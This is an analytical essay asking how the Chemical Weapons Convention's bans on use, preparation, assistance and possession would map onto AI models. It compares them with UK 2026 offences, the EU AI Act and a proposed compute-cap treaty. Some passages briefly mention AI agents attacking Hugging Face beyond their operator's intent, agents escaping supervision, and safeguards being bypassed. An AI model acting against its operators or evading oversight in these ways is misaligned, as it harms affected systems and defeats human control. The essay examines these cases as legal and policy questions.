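A state that fires one nerve-gas shell has used a chemical weapon, no matter who owned the shell or how few others the state had. In 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, formally accused Syria of using chemical weapons, by 29 votes to 3 with 9 abstentions. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the ban on use as one of the treaty's least ambiguous provisions. The ban is easier to apply to AI than any of the prohibitions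 in Article I(1)(a), because it sets no minimum amount, and it applies equally to someone who runs the weights and someone who only has remote access.

A law would still have to define "use". Asking a model any question is a use of it, so a literal ban would forbid running the model at all. If the law followed the Convention and looked at purpose, it would forbid using a model's dangerous capability to do harm. Most of those harms are already crimes. Breaking into a hospital's computers, for example, is illegal whether a person or a model wrote the code. The ban would add more to international law, because no treaty specifically forbids governments to carry out cyberattacks.

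A ban on use also applies only at the last step. After a gas attack on one town, other governments can still punish the attacker and send masks to the next town. If a single run of a model could cause a catastrophe, as Scher and colleagues fear, governments might have no chance to respond. A ban on use can still deter people who expect to survive and face punishment, but it can't replace the bans on earlier acts.

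The term "use" also does not fit a model that acts without its operator's intent. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was using them only to run a test. If "use" requires an intention to do harm, the ban would miss such incidents, and if it doesn't, an operator could breach the ban by accident. The Convention has largely avoided this problem because a leak from a depot is not a use of chemical weapons in any ordinary sense.

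The law on soldiers offers a better starting point. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do in their official role, even if they disobey orders. A treaty could likewise hold a government responsible for every AI instance it launches. Legal work on military AI has not gone far in this direction. Boutin observes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that most of the debate has concerned autonomous weapons and neglected other military applications. Such a rule would settle who is responsible for an attack and give governments a reason to supervise their agents, but it would not stop agents that had already escaped supervision.

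### Preparing to use one

Article I(1)(c) forbids "any military preparations" to use chemical weapons. According to the U.S. government, these may include planning, organisation and training for that purpose. The clause therefore covers a state that has neither produced nor retained chemical weapons. For example, a state would be in breach if its army wrote firing plans for nerve-gas shells and trained its gunners to handle them, while relying on an ally to supply the shells in wartime.

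The ban on preparing to use a weapon may matter more for AI than for chemistry, because preparation can take longer than getting the weapon. A government can download an open-weight model in an afternoon, but to attack another country's electricity grid with it, it also needs staff who can direct the model, software that connects it to other systems, and knowledge of the target. These preparations can take months, and the people involved might reveal them.

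The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) describes armed forces building AI into weapon systems, communication platforms, and systems that analyse intelligence or recommend targets. A treaty could not treat all of this as preparation to use. The Convention's test of purpose would allow an army to build a model into its supply system but not to train a unit to attack a foreign power grid with the model.

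A command system in which officers can ask a model anything is harder to judge, because it makes lawful and unlawful uses equally easy. Inspectors would have to look at what the system blocks and what the officers practise in exercises. Intelligence agencies and private contractors carry out many cyberattacks, so inspectors would also need to look beyond the armed forces, and an AI treaty would do better to leave out the word "military".

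Using a model to prepare a chemical attack is already unlawful for a member state. In *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention*, a statement for the Harvard Sussex Program, Ghionis (2025) urged the Convention's members to consider how AI might affect the planning, storage, targeting and dissemination of chemical agents, as well as laboratory work. An army that asked a model to plan a gas attack would still be planning to use chemical weapons.

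Lawful defence against chemical weapons can look much like preparation to use them, because an army needs masks and decontamination drills in either case. The Convention therefore permits protective equipment and, for protective work, some toxic chemicals.

An AI treaty would need to permit two kinds of defensive work. The first is using filters that block dangerous requests and software that detects intruders. The second is testing, in which a government runs a dangerous model against its own networks or searches common software for flaws so that the makers can repair them. Testing also trains staff in the skills used in an attack and produces a list of flaws that would help an attacker. The exemption for testing would therefore have to depend on whether the system's owner agreed to the test and whether the team reported the flaws or kept them for later use. Inspectors could check the reports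 against the repairs that software companies made.

### How far "assist" reaches

Article I(1)(d) forbids a state party to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the Convention prohibits a state party from doing. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons repeats these words, so interpretations of that treaty are also useful for interpreting the Convention.

The ICRC's *The prohibition to assist, encourage or induce prohibited activities* interprets "in any way" in the Convention's ban on assistance to include failures to act, and "anyone" to include individuals and armed groups. It cites Krutzsch and colleagues' commentary on the Convention, which counts money, technical know-how, specialist staff, military instructors and help with concealment as assistance. A state can be in breach even if the person it helps never makes a weapon.

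The ICRC limits this breadth by requiring that the help contribute significantly to the forbidden act in the normal course of events. The help need not be essential or direct, but remote or minimal contributions don't count. Encouraging or inducing someone means making the act significantly more attractive to them.

Governments disagree about what counts as assistance. When Australia joined the mine treaty, which has the same clause, it declared that assistance meant "actual and direct physical participation". Britain's broader definition included planning, training and transport. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement* counts 40 states that in 2024 assisted, encouraged or induced acts forbidden by the nuclear treaty.

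The clause does not specify whether the helper must know what the help is for. During negotiations on the nuclear treaty, Sweden proposed adding the word "intentionally", but other states did not accept it. Austria suggested that knowledge was enough, but after the treaty was adopted it described assistance as measures taken for the purpose of supporting a forbidden activity, which comes closer to requiring intent. The International Law Commission's rule on one state helping another to break the law requires knowledge of the circumstances. Requiring knowledge seems the better reading of the Convention too. Otherwise, a state could breach the Convention by exporting an ordinary chemical to a buyer who lied. Requiring intent would excuse a supplier who knew about a weapons programme but wanted only the money.

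### Chips, cloud computing, data and methods

If an AI treaty copied the clause, it would cover people who help to build a forbidden model without ever handling one.

A company that sells 10,000 chips for a forbidden training run makes a significant contribution, but the buyer is unlikely to reveal the plan, and nearly all such chips go to lawful work. The ICRC considers exports of dual-use material compatible with the nuclear treaty if they have no causal link to a forbidden act and the exporter has no guilty knowledge. By the same reasoning, a chip seller would breach the ban on assisting only if it learned about the run before delivery. The Convention also regulates sales of risky chemicals directly. A state that exports Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member must first obtain a certificate of their intended use. A similar requirement for large chip sales would apply even when the seller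 suspected nothing.

Cloud companies supply the computing during a training run, so they can see roughly how many chips a job uses and for how long, and they can stop it. A company that discovered halfway through that a customer was training a forbidden model, and let the job continue, would be assisting from the day it found out. Because assisting requires knowledge, companies would have a reason not to look, so a law would also have to require large providers to ask what their customers are doing.

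Training data copied from the public web helps every language model, and its link to any one dangerous ability is remote. Laboratory records on making and stabilising nerve agents, by contrast, have few lawful buyers, and their seller could hardly claim ignorance. As Krutzsch and colleagues interpret the Convention, selling such records to a weapons programme is already assistance, with or without AI, because it supplies technical know-how.

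A published training method may contribute more to a forbidden project than any shipment of chips, but its author doesn't know who will read it. The Convention's preamble favours the free exchange of scientific information for permitted purposes. Ordinary publication would therefore fall outside the ban on assistance, and governments would need an explicit rule to restrict it, like the limits on research that Scher and colleagues propose. Someone who sent the same method to a forbidden project, with advice on adapting it, would be assisting the project even if the method were already public.

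### A company's model and the existing Convention

*Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, a commentary in Modern Diplomacy, argues that any use of AI to pursue the Convention's forbidden goals would in principle fall under Article I. That is right when a state is the user. But if a company's model helps somebody make a nerve agent, the argument doesn't settle whether the state where the company is based has also broken the treaty.

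In international law, a private company's acts do not normally count as its government's acts unless the government directs or controls them. Otherwise, the government is responsible only for its own wrongdoing, either assisting or neglecting its duty under Article VII to control private people. The Trench's *Taking stock of the CW ban* quotes that duty as covering both "natural and legal persons", so it includes companies. *The Compliance Provisions*, an analysis of how the treaty gets states to comply, calls the requirement to pass laws controlling private people possibly the most important innovation in the whole system.

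| What happened | Is the company's state in breach? |
|---|---|
| A ministry supplied the model to a foreign nerve-agent programme, knowing its purpose | Yes, under Article I(1)(d) |
| The government knew that the company was helping such a programme and did nothing | Probably under Article VII, and arguably under Article I(1)(d), since failing to act can be assistance |
| The state has no law against private assistance with chemical weapons | Yes, under Article VII, even if nobody misuses a model |
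| A criminal got round the model's safeguards, and neither the company nor the government knew | No |

A state can breach the existing Convention through a company's model, but a harmful answer from the model is not enough to establish a breach. The difficult cases fall between the second and last rows of the table. For example, government testers might find that a model gives useful help with nerve agents but not object to its release. They would know about a risk but not about any particular weapon, which probably doesn't amount to knowledge of the circumstances.

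Proving a significant contribution would also be hard. In a pre-release trial, Gupta and colleagues could not confirm that their model materially improved novices' chemical plans. But that result concerns one model and the average participant, and one person's conversation records could show that the model supplied the step that person was missing.

Whether such a record exists depends on how the supplier offers its model. A company that sells remote access can keep its customers' questions. But capable models now run on local hardware, so nobody can rely on a cloud provider to detect misuse (Arms Control Association, *Unleashing AI for Peace*). *The Sarin shortcut* (Jogalekar, 2025) makes a similar point about commercial chemistry software, whose vendors cannot see misuse because customers guard their own intellectual property. A supplier that cannot see how its product is used is therefore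 unlikely to be liable for assistance, even if that product helps more than a monitored one.

### What the OPCW's working group examined

The OPCW working group whose report on AI appeared in March 2026 had 15 members from 14 member states, including specialists from universities and the chemical and technology industries. The Director-General set it up to examine how AI affects the Convention's purpose and what risks and opportunities AI creates. In 2025, the group met in The Hague and Shanghai and heard 26 presentations. Among other questions, it considered which warning signs might reveal misuse and which existing safeguards could help prevent it.

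Part of the group's answer concerns vendors of AI tools that plan chemical syntheses, some of whom do little or nothing to check their users. The group also examined cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that customers order over the internet. A customer who combined the two could in principle use software to help design a complex molecule and have a distant laboratory make it, without touching any ingredients. Authorities that watch purchases of chemicals and equipment would see only part of the activity. The group also warned that somebody might design toxic molecules to fool AI-based detectors into classing them as harmless.

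A cloud laboratory would contribute more than any of the suppliers above, because it would make the chemical. Whether it had knowingly assisted would depend largely on what it asked the customer and what was in its records.

The group recommended that the OPCW:

- keep monitoring AI and automated laboratories, with technical assessments and practical exercises;
- maintain a list of vendors of AI synthesis-planning tools, with special attention to those open to the public without verification;
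- warn these vendors about the risks and encourage them to govern access actively;
- build partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific publishers.

The group also described measures that vendors could take, such as verifying users' identities, screening requests for prohibited chemicals and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. These are suggestions, but contact with vendors could have a legal effect the group does not discuss. A vendor that kept serving a customer after receiving a specific warning about them would find it much harder to deny knowledge.

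The group treats misuse as a practical problem of access and detection. Neither its findings on misuse nor the questions it lists from its terms of reference address how Article I applies to a model. The group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but thinks the organisation could contribute to certification standards.

Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, points out that the OPCW cannot compel a company to submit its safety tests for outside review or to consult it before releasing a model. Companies are hiring their own specialists, but these staff answer to the company. Anthropic, for example, advertised for a policy manager on chemical weapons and explosives with at least five years' experience in the field. Sofi wants the law to require all developers to submit tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an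 expert outside body.

A member state could introduce much of this without amending the Convention. The Convention already requires every member to have a national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW. A state could require AI developers on its territory to report their models' results on chemical weapons tests to that office, which could then share them with the OPCW under the Convention's rules on confidential information.

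## The verbs chosen in AI laws and treaty drafts

A few lawmakers and treaty drafters have written prohibitions on AI itself, and none of them copied the Convention's whole list of verbs. Their choices are limited evidence of which verbs a drafter needs when the prohibited item is a file, because there are few such texts and the one closest to a ban on possessing a model, a British criminal offence, dates only from 2026.

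### The British offence on abuse-image generators

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 for England and Wales, and the next two sections create matching ones for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The offence concerns tools for making child sexual abuse (CSA) images. A person commits it by:

- making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images";
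- possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing that somebody has made or adapted for that use.

The images include photographs, computer-made pictures that look like photographs, and some drawings. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. The offence does not mention AI or weights, but a weights file is information in electronic form. A website that runs a model on its own server and sends back pictures is a service, so its operator supplies a generator without giving anybody the weights. American lawyers argued in the summer of 2026 about whether access to a model counts as an export, and the British definition avoids that argument by including services. However, it is unclear how anyone could "possess" a service.

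The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Directors and managers who consent to a company's offence, or connive at it, are also guilty. The offence also applies to British nationals and companies abroad, much as Article VII of the Convention requires of laws on chemical weapons.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* may not be in force yet. The Act became law on 29 April 2026 but takes effect in stages, on days that ministers appoint. On 25 August the official online copy still marked section 72 as "prospective". Ministers have since started other parts of the Act, including new powers against anti-social behaviour, which regulations of 2 September brought in from 26 October, according to Mondaq's *Crime And Police Act 2026* (2026). Unless ministers have also appointed a day for section 72, having a model it covers is not yet an offence under it.

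### Who may hold a generator

For possession only, the Act gives a defence to somebody who received a generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. People charged with possessing, supplying or offering a generator also have a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Makers and adapters do not have this second defence, presumably because anyone who makes or adapts a thing for a purpose knows that purpose.

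The remaining defences protect anyone acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world. They also protect the three British intelligence agencies in any of their functions, and the communications regulator Ofcom in its work on online safety. Researchers get no general defence, but a separate part of the Act lets a minister permit particular organisations to possess generators, for example to test what the models can do, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026).

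A limit on quantity could not keep these exceptions small, and the same is true of exceptions to a ban on retaining dangerous weights. The Act therefore limits who may have a copy.

A network operator commits no offence by carrying a user's file if it did not start the transmission, choose the recipient or alter the contents. Temporary copies that its machines make automatically in transit are also exempt. A site that stores files for its users is exempt if it did not know that a file was a generator and removed it promptly on finding out. A model-hosting site such as Hugging Face would therefore not have to inspect every upload, but it could not keep offering a file once told what it was. This would settle most of the difficulty about thousands of innocent people passing on a published model, but the file could circulate until someone reported it.

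### A test of design

The factsheet describes how offenders train an ordinary image model further on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sometimes sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Making, possessing and sharing the images was already a crime, but the models were legal.

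According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The statute contains no exemption for developers, so this assurance depends on the words "made or adapted for use". A company that trains a general image model has not made it for creating abuse images, even if a determined user could create them with it.

Unlike the Convention's general purpose criterion, section 72 does not make a file's classification depend on the holder's intentions. Someone who downloads an ordinary image model to produce abuse images does not possess a generator unless he adapts the model. Someone who downloads a model he knows has been adapted for abuse images does possess one, even if he uses it only for landscapes. Like the Convention's definition of a munition, the Act's test depends on what the item was designed to do.

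The Act goes further than the Convention in one respect. Britain already had an offence of possessing a "paedophile manual", and section 75 extends it to any item that contains advice on creating abuse images, whereas the Convention does not forbid possessing a recipe for sarin. Section 75 was still marked as prospective in August.

### The nudification offence, which leaves out possession

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* deals with "nudification" tools, which typically turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. It came into force on 29 June 2026, and in October the Home Office issued guidance for the police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes the offence as making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply such a tool. The statute uses the same four verbs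 and does not include "possess".

| | Abuse-image generators | Nudification tools |
|---|---|---|
| Make or adapt | Yes | Yes |
| Supply or offer to supply | Yes | Yes |
| Possess | Yes | No |
| How a court identifies the tool | Made or adapted for that use | A reasonable person would think it made or supplied for that use |
| Main defence for a supplier | Did not know, and had no cause to suspect | Took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
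| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |

In their February 2026 *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) told the opposition that the second offence would target the people and companies who design, supply and profit from the tools, "rather than focussing on the individuals using such tools". They did not mention possession, but someone who has such a tool and does not supply it is usually a user, so a decision not to target users would explain why the offence leaves out the verb "possess".

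Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent is an offence, and so is asking somebody else to create one. These offences can't fully explain why possessing a tool for generating such images is not a crime, because creating an abuse image of a child was already a crime when Parliament made it an offence to possess a tool for generating one.

A likelier difference is that nudification tools have some lawful uses. An adult may make a nudified picture of himself or of a consenting partner, and a possession offence would criminalise people who have the tool for either purpose. Only officials and authorised testers can lawfully produce the images that section 72 is about.

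The nudification offence also comes closer to covering the makers of general models. Hanson and Levitt wrote that it would capture apps, websites, AI models and bots, whether used with or without consent. A developer that releases a general image model without filters and sees it become popular for nudification could struggle to persuade a court that no reasonable person would think it was supplying a nudification tool. The developer would have a defence if it had taken all reasonable steps against misuse. Courts have yet to decide whether publishing a model's weights with removable filters meets that standard.

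### The European Union's market verbs

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists prohibited practices. For most of them, it forbids "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of an AI system. The practices include scoring people by their social behaviour, manipulating them in ways that cause significant harm, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons.

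The verbs in the EU AI Act come from product law. Placing a system on the market means supplying it commercially in the EU for the first time, whether or not the customer pays. Putting it into service means supplying it to someone for first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose. The Act generally does not cover research, testing and development before either step, and it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

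A company could therefore build a system for scoring citizens and keep it on its own computers, and would breach Article 5 only when it sold the system or began to use it. This works fairly well for the listed practices, because a scoring system harms nobody until someone uses it. It would not work for model weights that are dangerous because they could be stolen, and the exclusion for national security would exempt governments' own models.

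The Act's ban on live facial recognition by police in public places is narrower still. It covers only use, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people or stopping an imminent terrorist attack. A ban on owning the equipment would have made these exceptions useless, because the police could not have had it ready when they were allowed to use it.

According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026 adds bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026. The EU has now legislated on the same two subjects as Britain, in a law originally built around the sale and use of products.

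### A treaty draft that cites the Convention

Miotti (2023) drafted a full treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* while working at the AI company Conjecture. No government has adopted it. He names the Chemical Weapons Convention as a source, along with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and another proposed AI treaty.

Article II(1) of Miotti's draft obliges each state to prohibit the civilian or military "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold. The threshold starts at 10²⁴ FLOP of training computation, the level at which the MIRI draft also bans training runs. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, states must regulate development and use, for example by requiring outside audits. Miotti's draft bans possession outright, whereas the MIRI draft concentrates on preventing new models.

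Leaving out "produce" barely weakens the draft, because the bans on development, possession and use already cover training, copying and running a model. Leaving out "stockpile" also matters little, since holding even one copy of a model breaks the ban on possession. Miotti deals separately with how many instances a holder can run, by requiring states to report large concentrations of advanced chips.

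He also drops "otherwise acquire", which matters a little more. A ministry that had ordered and paid for a forbidden model from a foreign laboratory would not possess it until the file arrived. The laboratory's government might stop the sale under the ban on transfer, but only if it had joined the treaty.

The lack of a ban on assistance is a larger gap. Suppose a member state sells 50,000 chips and lends engineers to a state outside the treaty that is planning a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The seller has not transferred an AI system, and it could argue that the development took place in another country. The draft's duty to report chips would not help, because the chips are no longer on the seller's territory. The Convention's "assist, encourage or induce" would cover this sale if the seller knew what it was for.

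The draft also has no counterpart to the Convention's duty to destroy, although a state that bans possession must want the files deleted. This omission would cause problems when the threshold changes. Miotti expects the threshold to fall as training methods improve, and the parties would review it at least once a year. If a hospital group had lawfully bought a model trained with 5×10²³ FLOP and the parties then lowered the limit to 3×10²³, the group would possess a forbidden system the next day, and the draft's obligations include no period for getting rid of it. British officials have faced a simpler version of this problem with another part of the 2026 Act, which bans possessing certain pornographic images. IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* reports that the Ministry of Justice regards possession as a continuing act, so people who saved the images before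 the ban had to delete them, including copies in cloud storage.

The draft's weakest provision covers the systems Miotti considers most dangerous. Article II(4) applies to human-level AI, superintelligence and other highly dangerous systems regardless of how much computation their training took, but it prohibits only development and use. If someone trained such a system with 5×10²³ FLOP, which is below the Moratorium Threshold, a state that stole the weights could keep them or pass them to an ally without breaching Article II(4) or the paragraph that applies above the threshold. This looks like an oversight, since the draft elsewhere refers to the "development, acquisition, possession, or use" of dangerous systems.

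His definition of FLOP has a smaller problem of the same kind, because it counts 32-bit operations and developers now do much of their training with shorter numbers. DeepSeek did most of the heavy computation for its V3 model in 8-bit numbers. If four 8-bit operations count as one 32-bit operation, the roughly 3×10²⁴ FLOP used to train V3 become 7.5×10²³, and the model is legal. His draft has no rule for converting between the two. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by using the raw count whenever that is higher.

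### The verbs side by side

The table sets the Convention's acts against these texts. A dash means that the text has no verb for the act.

| Convention | UK abuse-image offence | UK nudification offence | EU AI Act, Article 5 (2024 text) | Miotti, Article II(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | Make, adapt | Make, adapt | — | Development |
| Produce | Make | Make | — | — |
| Otherwise acquire | — | — | — | — |
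| Stockpile | Possess | — | — | Possession |
| Retain | Possess | — | — | Possession |
| Transfer | Supply, offer to supply | Supply, offer to supply | Place on the market, put into service | Transfer, deployment |
| Use | — | — | Use | Use |
| Prepare to use | — | — | — | — |
| Assist | — | — | — | — |
| Destroy | — | — | — | — |

Every text forbids some form of handing over, and none uses the Convention's "stockpile". Both British offences use "make" where the Convention has "develop" and "produce", and the two texts that forbid keeping a model use a single word for it. The drafters apparently saw no use for distinguishing the stages that matter so much for a nerve agent.

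"Adapt" is a useful British addition to the Convention's verbs. The Convention doesn't need it because a chemist who alters an agent produces a new chemical. But a person who fine-tunes someone else's model may deny having made or developed anything, and a ban on adapting models would still cover them. It would also cover people who need only a few chips to fine-tune a model, whom a limit on computation would miss.

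The empty rows at the bottom have different explanations. English criminal law already punishes people who help or encourage almost any offence, so Parliament did not need to repeat the verb in a particular statute. A treaty has no general law of comparable strength behind it, only the rule that a state may not knowingly help another break an obligation that binds them both, so Miotti's treaty draft needed the verb.

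The British texts omit "use" because other offences already cover the images that users make. Drafters could likewise rely on existing laws against hacking or murder to cover the use of a dangerous model, but only for users whom a court can reach.

### When drafters forbid possession

Drafters may be banning possession of models built for one harmful purpose but not of general models. Section 72 fits this pattern because it bans possession of models trained on abuse images but not of ordinary image models that could be misused. The European Union and Britain have also left people free to possess general models.

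But two of the texts contradict the inference. A nudification tool can be as specialised as an abuse-image generator, yet Parliament did not ban possessing one in the Act that banned possessing the other. Miotti's possession ban applies to any sufficiently large model, even one used only for translation.

The four texts better fit a rule about lawful holders, under which drafters forbid possession when they think no ordinary person has an acceptable reason for it. Parliament took that view of abuse-image generators but evidently not of nudification tools, some of whose users have consent. Miotti takes the same view of every model above his threshold, because he thinks nobody can yet control what such models might do. On this account, a file's specialised purpose matters because it usually rules out innocent reasons for keeping it, but enough danger can outweigh the innocent reasons that remain.

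The only one of the four texts that forbids possessing general models is a treaty draft, which no legislature has had to pass. Four texts are too few to establish a rule, but a treaty draft loses its author no votes. A government proposing the same ban would face the hospitals, programmers and companies that already use the models, and would have to say what they should do instead. The British government avoided that argument with its offence on abuse images by assuring AI developers that the offence was not aimed at them.

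A law might treat a specialised weapons model like an abuse-image generator. If someone fine-tuned a model on nerve-agent synthesis, the phrase "made or adapted for use" would cover it without any threshold, and few people could claim a good reason to keep it. The phrase would not cover a general model that had learned the same thing from chemistry textbooks. To ban possession of a general model, a legislature would have to consider what the model can do and accept that its owner may have bought it for another purpose.

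### From a criminal offence to a ban between states

The British offence shows that a legislature can ban possession of a model file and write defences for people who receive one by accident. It is weaker evidence that such a ban works, because section 72 was not yet in force when ministers published their factsheet, and nobody had been convicted under it. A ban may also work within one country for reasons that would not apply between states.

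Police can search a suspect's home and seize his computer. At the border, according to the factsheet, the Act will let officers require travellers to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it holds abuse material. A scan of about 15 seconds then looks for files already in a police database. It would miss a model adapted the week before, so even with these powers the police depend on informants, payments and the images themselves to find the holder. Inspectors visiting another country would have weaker powers, and a government could hide a dangerous model without producing anything they could trace.

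Criminal law is useful even if the police catch only some offenders, but partial enforcement might not be enough when a single copy of a model could cause a catastrophe.

No government believes that having abuse-image generators would make it safer. Many would believe this of a model that could break into a rival's networks, and they would suspect the rival of keeping one too. The British offence has never had to work amid such suspicion. Parliament could also give the intelligence agencies a defence covering any of their functions with little risk to the law's purpose, since nobody expects them to trade in abuse images. Under a treaty on dangerous models, the same agencies would be among the most likely to keep a forbidden copy, and a clause copied from the British Act would excuse them.
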